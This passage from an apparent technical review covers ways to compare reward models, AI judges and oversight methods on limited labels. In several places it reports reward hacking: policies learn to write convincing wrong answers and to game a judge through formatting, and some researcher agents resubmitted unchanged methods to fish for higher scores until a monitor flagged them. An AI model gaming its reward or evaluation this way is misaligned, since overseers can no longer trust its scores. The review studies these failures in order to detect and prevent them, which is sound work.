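The score may also favour reward models that reason like Gemini, because Gemini 3 Pro both prepared the reference reasons and did the checking. The underlying problem still seems real, since *RightDiff* (2026) describes a reward model whose reasons focused less and less on the differences that mattered while its verdicts kept earning about the same reward.

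*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants. Each test item pairs two answers that are good in general, but only one meets that user's criteria. Six reward models were each used to train a small policy, and an AI judge given the criteria graded the results. The benchmark's ranking of the reward models had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the ranking of their policies, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks.

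With only six models, a random ranking would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues argue that their rankings are robust because they measured each model's accuracy on roughly 770 to 1,070 pairs per subject. That makes each accuracy fairly precise, but the correlation still has only six data points.

| Study | Reward models used in training | Ground truth | Link with training results |
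|---|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Another reward model | Accuracy −0.40, variance 0.83, both together 0.94 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Nine tests | A rough signal for weak models, little for decent ones |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Eight tests | Accuracy 0.37, fidelity 0.95 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | An AI judge with the user's criteria | Accuracy 0.37 (rank correlation) |

None of these studies had people grade the trained policies, so errors shared between AI models may have raised some of the scores.

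### Training finds the errors

A benchmark measures a reward model's errors on outputs that already exist. Training a policy on the reward model's scores makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that score highly by mistake. True quality usually rises at first, then falls while the reward keeps rising. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, and the drop from 0.83 to 0.80 in the three-answer example is a mild case.

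Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human preferences, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and tracked how outputs chosen with the small models scored under the large one. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) still cites the work as evidence that optimising a learned reward too far can lower scores on a separate reference. For picking the best of $n$ drafts, the true gain followed a simple curve:

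$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen outputs have moved from the policy's usual ones. The constant $\alpha$ describes how much the reward model helps at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly its errors offset that benefit. The curve for reinforcement learning was similar, with $\log d$ in place of $d$ inside the brackets.

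Two such curves can cross, so the better reward model may depend on how hard the lab optimises. Suppose model A has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, and model B has $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The KL divergence from picking the best of $n$ drafts is about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. A gains more with four drafts (0.64 against 0.57), but B gains more with 1,000 (1.35 against 0.95). They tie at about 15 drafts, so a lab that tests with only a few would pick A, even if it plans to use many more and B would then do better.

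Judges that see no reference answer are especially easy to exploit. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics, with their own verdicts as the reward and most of their reasoning switched off. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. The models had become better at writing convincing wrong answers, which also fooled judges from other model families. A strict panel of judges from three families still accepted 55% of them.

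Zhou points out that a policy's pass rate can exceed its accuracy by at most one minus the accuracy. Deception can add at most 5 percentage points to the pass rate of a policy that is right 95% of the time, but up to 80 points if the policy is right only 20% of the time. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that the policy usually gets wrong.

Whether a judge fails can depend on the policy it trains. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) reports that a Qwen3-4B policy's score on a test of short factual questions, as judged by GPT-4o, jumped from about 5% to 95% in the middle of training. Only 6.7% of the answers that GPT-4o marked correct contained the reference answer. The policy had learned to format its answers with headings, bullets and bold type in a style that the judge accepted. Three other models showed nothing unusual, so a lab that tested the judge only on those models would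 have thought it was safe.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but accepting bad answers seems to do far more harm in training than rejecting good ones. In an experiment on rules that control access to software, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that damage rose steeply with wrongful acceptances (a slope of 0.94) and barely at all with wrongful rejections (0.07). The result comes from a single random seed and 80 test episodes, so the exact ratio may not hold. The direction makes sense, though, because the policy is rewarded for a bad answer that gets accepted but mostly just misses a chance to learn when a good one is rejected.

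Strictness can also cause problems if the errors follow a pattern. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when judges doubt the same kind of answer, the trained model learns to refuse, and combining them doesn't prevent this. It also cites earlier work in which ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it, partly because the models shared errors.

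Judges don't always fail in this way. The reward in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* is the probability that an answer is correct, and over 25,600 samples from training, its average never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. Its probabilities were off by about 7 points on average, half the error of an ordinary judge built on the same model. This is encouraging, but the run was fairly short, and exploitation can start late. Carro and colleagues cite early evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback, though they consider judge exploitation an open problem.

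### Auditing the judge with the policy's own outputs

Of the checks that a lab can run before training, the one with the best record for predicting exploitation looks at the judge and the policy together. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, reasoned that a policy can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the flawed answer and the judge accepts it. They call the expected number of such rewards per training step the *exposure*:

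$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of answers per step, $p$ is the share of the policy's answers that have the flaw, and FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of those flawed answers that the judge accepts. With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 1% of answers and that the judge misses 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. A flaw that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge misses 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1, so the policy should exploit it first, even though the judge is better at catching it.

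Lyu and colleagues tested this on 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone symbol or a stock opening phrase. In 12 of their 36 main training runs, the policy learned to exploit at least one kind. The first kind it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. For ten further runs, they recorded predictions beforehand, and the predictions based on exposure correctly identified the first kind exploited in nine.

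Exposure separated the flaws that a policy exploited from those it didn't with an AUROC of 0.974, where 0.5 is guessing. The false-positive rate alone reached 0.937, and the judge's ordinary accuracy only 0.379. The last comparison is a little unfair, because a judge has a single accuracy figure, which is the same for all its flaws. But accuracy also failed as a way to compare judges. A judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in one of three.

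The audit took only 4,000 answers from the policy, about 5% of what one training run generates, and about 6,600 verdicts from each judge. It needs no experts, because an answer consisting of a single symbol is wrong for any question.

However, the evidence that the audit works comes only from favourable conditions. These flaws hardly ever occur naturally in the policy's answers (19 times in 174,760), so Lyu and colleagues added examples to the policy's earlier training data. The audit covers only flaws that somebody has thought to list, and it predicts which flaw the policy exploits first, but not which ones take over later. All the exploitation occurred on problems that the policy rarely solved, where a wrongly accepted answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward. Tasks that nobody can check may well resemble these problems.

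Plausible wrong answers are harder to audit, because someone has to know that they are wrong. Still, a few trusted labels on the right outputs can be enough to reveal a faulty judge. In Zhou's experiment, the judge passed 72% of answers before training, when only 20% were correct. At least 72% of the accepted answers were therefore wrong, and an expert who checked 30 accepted answers would have seen the problem before training began.

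The most direct check is to train a policy briefly with each candidate and have experts grade samples from several checkpoints. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a panel of three judges from different model families instead of experts. This can reveal when a policy is exploiting the judge it was trained against, but the errors in Zhou's experiment would have fooled much of such a panel.

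If experts label 100 outputs per checkpoint, the estimated pass rate has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large gap between reward and quality. Testing five candidate reward models at four checkpoints each requires five training runs and 2,000 labels. A lab could need fewer of both if it first drops candidates that give the policy's outputs nearly equal scores or accept many of its wrong answers.

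## How should many candidate methods be compared on a limited number of labels?

A lab that compares many methods should expect the top scorer to be worse than it looks, and should spend most of its labels on the methods that could still be the best. The problem is growing because AI agents can now propose hundreds of methods in a few days, far more than experts could test thoroughly.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

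Suppose a lab tests 20 equally good methods, and each score has an independent standard error of 6 points. On average, the highest score will be about 11 points, or 1.87 standard errors, above the methods' true value. This is called the winner's curse, and it occurs here even though the top-scoring method is no better than the rest. The overestimate would be about 7 points with five methods and 15 with a hundred.

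Testing every method on the same items reduces the inflation in the best method's score because hard items lower all the scores together. If the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the best of the 20 methods appears about 5.6 points above average instead of 11.

Real methods also differ in quality. If their true qualities have a standard deviation of 3 points and the errors are again independent, the top scorer's inflated score puts it about 12.5 points above average, when its true quality is only 2.5 points above. The best available method is about 5.6 points above average, so the lab's expected selection regret from choosing the top scorer is 3.1 points.

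The simplest way to correct the score is to test the winner again on fresh items. The other methods don't need a second test. Because the fresh items weren't used to choose the winner, its new score is right on average, as long as the labels are too.

A lab can also correct the scores without new labels by shrinking them towards their mean:

$$\hat T_i = \bar P + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_i^2}\,(P_i-\bar P)$$

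Here $\bar P$ is the average score, $s_i$ is the standard error of method $i$'s score, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true qualities. The lab can estimate $\tau^2$ by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the observed scores. In the example, this gives 45 − 36 = 9, so the fraction is 9/45, or 0.2, and a lead of 12.5 points shrinks to 2.5. But with only 20 methods, the true $\tau^2$ could be anywhere from zero to about 60.

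Shrinking doesn't change the ranking if every score is equally noisy, but it can if some methods have fewer labels. A score 12 points above average with a standard error of 9 shrinks to 1.2 points above. A score 6 points above average with a standard error of 3 shrinks to 3.0 points above, so the second method is the better choice.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the inflation on public leaderboards in another way. They repeatedly draw a smaller sample of a benchmark's tasks and find the model that ranks first on it. They then measure how far that model's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark, and rescale the average excess to the benchmark's full size.

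On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 systems tied for first with 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven of those times by less than 0.9 points. On an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks, the inflation was 3.9 points. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the top-ranked model's score from 2.4 points to 0.7.

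Labs face the same problem when they try many prompts for one AI judge. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recommend freezing a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly splitting a separate set of items in two. One part determines how much weight each prompt gets, and the other measures the weighted performance. This avoids scoring a prompt on the same items used to set its weight. But with the weights in their main experiments, a prompt that scores 80% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 70%, so the measured performance is close to the shortlist's average. A lab that plans to use only the top prompt would need weights that favor the best prompts more strongly.

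### Using one test set again and again

If a lab uses the scores from a test set to design its next methods, those methods start to fit the chance features of that test set, so it is no longer a fresh test for them.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case in which someone submits random answers to a yes/no test, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 200 test items and 100 random submissions, the combined answers score about 65%, although they would be right only half the time on new items. A researcher could accidentally do something similar by keeping every change that raised the score.

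Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated such an accident in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using random labels and 10,000 unrelated variables. They looked for variables that correlated with the labels in both a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each. A classifier built from 500 of these variables had a holdout accuracy of over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%.

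Their remedy, the *reusable holdout*, limits how much each query reveals:

1. The algorithm compares a method's score on the training set with its score on the holdout set.
2. If the two are close (within about 4 points in their experiment), it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set.
3. If they aren't close, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
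4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

This prevented the false gain in the experiment, which used looser settings than the paper's theorem requires. The theorem's guarantee is impractical for expert labels because keeping 100 answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence would take about 1.4 million holdout items, even with a budget of one.

The *Ladder* is simpler. A submission gets a new score only if it beats the best score by a set margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the best score, so small lucky gains provide no feedback to build on. In the version Blum and Hardt recommend for practical use, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. For two judges that disagree on 15% of 200 items, that is about 2.7 points.

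With $k$ submissions and $n$ labels, the error of an ordinary leaderboard under attack can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. With a suitable fixed margin, the Ladder's error grows no faster than $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. With 4,000 labels, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by ten but raises the second by about 11%. The Ladder also seems to have little downside in normal use. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

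*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of labels needed for the Ladder's guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A lab whose agents share their findings should therefore run one Ladder for all of them instead of one for each agent.

Reusing a test set has often done little harm to rankings. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) retested image classifiers on new photographs after years of competition on the same benchmark. Accuracy fell, but each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one on the new test. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites similar evidence from Kaggle, where public scores predicted well how entries ranked on private data.

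*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports the most direct test, which involved training 36,000 models on image and language tasks. Choosing a model's settings on the test set inflated its score, but the ranking barely changed when every model was tuned this way.

This is less reassuring for a lab comparing oversight methods. ImageNet's usual test has 50,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.2 points, compared with about 3 points for 200 expert labels. The lab may also have made more attempts at some methods than others. With independent errors and a standard error of 3 points, the best of 30 versions of one method will appear about 6 points better on average than a single version of another, even if all the versions are equally good. Unequal attempts were part of the problem when Anthropic's agents competed with human-tuned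 methods in April 2026.

### How Anthropic chose among its agents' methods

In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger study with better safeguards, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of small open models. The study covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and together usually tried at least 150 methods.

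The agents optimised three to five benchmarks at once, with about 200 test examples each. A method's score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed. The agents therefore had to improve on every benchmark to score well. For example, a method that closed 80%, 80% and 5% of three gaps would score 32%, compared with 55% under an ordinary average.

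When one team optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of that gap but only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark, and it did worse than the untrained model on a third (−11.9%). More examples from the first benchmark wouldn't have revealed this failure. The hidden benchmark that the study normally used as a check wouldn't have revealed it either, because the method closed 69.4% of the gap there.

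In the main study, the researchers took the leading methods for each failure and chose the one that did best on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They then tested the chosen method with Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another over several turns. Choosing a method by its score on the hidden benchmark could inflate that score. Petri gave a fair test of the choice because nobody had used it to select methods, though it is only a proxy for how a model behaves in real use.

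The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap on the benchmarks that the agents optimised. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are "biased upwards", because each is the best of many noisy scores. In a rough calculation with 200 examples and an untrained score of 50%, the share of the gap closed has a standard error of up to 7 points on one benchmark, or about 3.5 points when averaged over four. The best of 150 equally good methods would then have its share overstated by about 9 points if the methods' errors were independent, and by less if they weren't.

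Luck can't explain most of the largest gains. The winning method for deception closed 82% of the gap, and Anthropic reports an average of 85% over several searches. In the Petri audits, models trained with the winning methods were also safer than the untrained models for almost every failure.

But a higher place on the leaderboard didn't always mean a safer model. The researchers audited four methods from different places on the leaderboard for each of two failures, scoring them from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer:

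| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For deception, the top-ranked method did no better than a mid-ranked one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may stop being informative above a certain level, or that such small models can't become much safer. Luck may also have raised the top scores. Four methods per failure are too few to tell which explanation is right, but a lab could have chosen a cheaper or simpler method from the top half with little apparent loss.

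Some agents tried to exploit the noise by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. A monitor found cheating of various kinds in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%), and 26 of these involved such resubmissions. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the cheating attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the researchers excluded them all from the reported results. A lab could remove the incentive to resubmit by averaging all the scores of an unchanged method instead of keeping the highest.

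### Sharing labels between judges

When methods give verdicts on the same items, one expert label can be used to score all of them, and labels on items where they all agree don't help compare them. In the earlier example, telling two judges apart with a 60% accurate expert took 4,060 items. The judges disagree on 15% of these, so the expert needs to label only about 610.

With more judges, more items are in dispute. Suppose eight judges each depart from the usual verdict on 8% of items, independently of one another. Any two judges disagree on about 15% of items, but at least one of the eight departs from the usual verdict on 49%. The expert would then label about 1,980 of the 4,060 items, and those labels would be enough to compare all 28 pairs of judges. As weaker judges are dropped, fewer items remain in dispute.

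*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) gives a test for deciding whether to replace one model with another. The user first sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest loss of accuracy they would accept. If the two models disagree on a share $\rho$ of items, their accuracies can't differ by more than $\rho$. For example, if two judges disagree on 2% of items, their accuracies are within 2 percentage points of each other. A lab with a tolerance of 3 points then needs no labels, once it has compared the judges on enough items to be sure of the disagreement rate.

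When the models disagree more often than that, the number of labels needed grows roughly as $\rho^2/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $\rho/\varepsilon^2$ for labelling items at random. In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of harmless updates needed no labels. When labels were needed, the method used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for random labelling. The theory covers verdicts that are either right or wrong but not open-ended outputs that someone has to grade.

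A lab can save more labels by choosing the most informative disputed items to label. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) tested a method for doing this when picking one of many trained classifiers. In the reported comparisons, the method needed 57% to 75% fewer labels than the best competing method to find a model within a point of the best. Prediction-powered estimates can reduce the number of labels further if a cheap grader is accurate enough on the disputed items.

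### Sequential halving when every policy needs its own labels

These savings mostly disappear when the candidates are reward models or debate protocols that the lab uses for training. Each candidate produces a different policy, which writes different answers, so experts have to grade each policy's answers separately. Giving the policies the same prompts still removes some noise from the comparison.

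*Sequential halving* avoids spending many of those labels on poor candidates. Karnin and colleagues proposed it in 2013 for choosing the best of several options on a fixed budget. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) describes the procedure: divide the round's budget equally among the options, drop the worse half, and repeat until one remains. With $n$ methods and a budget of $T$ labels, each of the $|S|$ methods still in contention gets this many new labels per round, rounded down:

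$$\frac{T}{|S|\,\lceil \log_2 n\rceil}$$

With eight methods and 2,400 labels, there are three rounds of 800 labels:

| Round | Methods left | New labels per method | Total per method | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 100 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 300 | 2.9 points |
| 3 | 2 | 400 | 700 | 1.9 points |

After the first round, the lab drops the four methods with the lowest pass rates. After the second, it uses all the labels so far to drop the lower two of the remaining four. After the third, it picks the better of the last two. Splitting the labels equally from the start would give each method 300.

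Suppose the policies' true pass rates are 70%, 65%, 60%, 60%, 55%, 55%, 50% and 50%. An equal split of the labels finds the best policy about 90% of the time, compared with about 97% for sequential halving. The gain comes from the last round, which gives the two most similar candidates more than twice as many labels as an equal split would.

*Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) describes sequential halving as near-optimal for a fixed budget when all scores are equally noisy, and extends it to unequal noise. A lab that doesn't know how many labels it will need can start with a small budget and double it each time the result is inconclusive.

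The scores from the search are biased estimates of quality. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that the average scores of eliminated options are too low, because bad luck helped eliminate them. A lab still needs fresh labels to report how good the winning method is.

Sequential halving also saves labels, but it saves training only if the lab stops training the policies it drops. Stopping early is risky because reward hacking can start late, so a method that leads after a short run may fall behind in a full one. The lab should either finish training all eight policies before it starts halving or have evidence that early rankings hold through full runs.

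### When to stop

Before collecting any labels, a lab should decide on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two policies with pass rates near 50%, reaching a pair accuracy of 95% takes about 540 labels per policy if the true gap is 5 points, 1,500 if it is 3 points and 13,500 if it is 1 point. If choosing the worse policy would lower quality by only a point, the 27,000 labels needed across both policies would probably be more useful elsewhere.

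The lab can then stop when it has shown that one method is better, when it has shown that the gap is too small to matter, or when it has run out of labels. If the threshold for a gap that matters is 3 points, the lab can treat two methods as equivalent when the 95% interval for the gap runs from −1 to +2 points. An interval from −2 to +6 points leaves the question open, so the lab shouldn't describe those methods as equally good.

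Checking the result repeatedly as labels arrive also makes a lab more likely to mistake luck for a real difference. If two methods are equally good and the lab runs a standard test with a 5% error rate at each of ten evenly spaced points, it has about a 19% chance of wrongly declaring a winner at least once. To avoid this, the lab can fix the number of labels in advance or, as Balachandran does, use wider confidence intervals that remain valid whenever it stops.

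If the difference between methods is too small to detect, the lab can report a tie. Xu and colleagues group models into tiers by resampling the tasks and recording the range of ranks each model occupies. On SWE-bench Verified, the top tier has 13 systems when these ranges cover 80% of the resampled ranks, and 29 when they cover 99%. A lab could choose among the top-tier methods based on cost, speed or how easily people can check the method's reasoning.

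When several judges are tied, taking their majority verdict may be even better than using just one of them, as long as they tend to make different mistakes. The lab can check whether the majority is worth the extra cost by labelling only the items where its verdict differs from the cheapest judge's.
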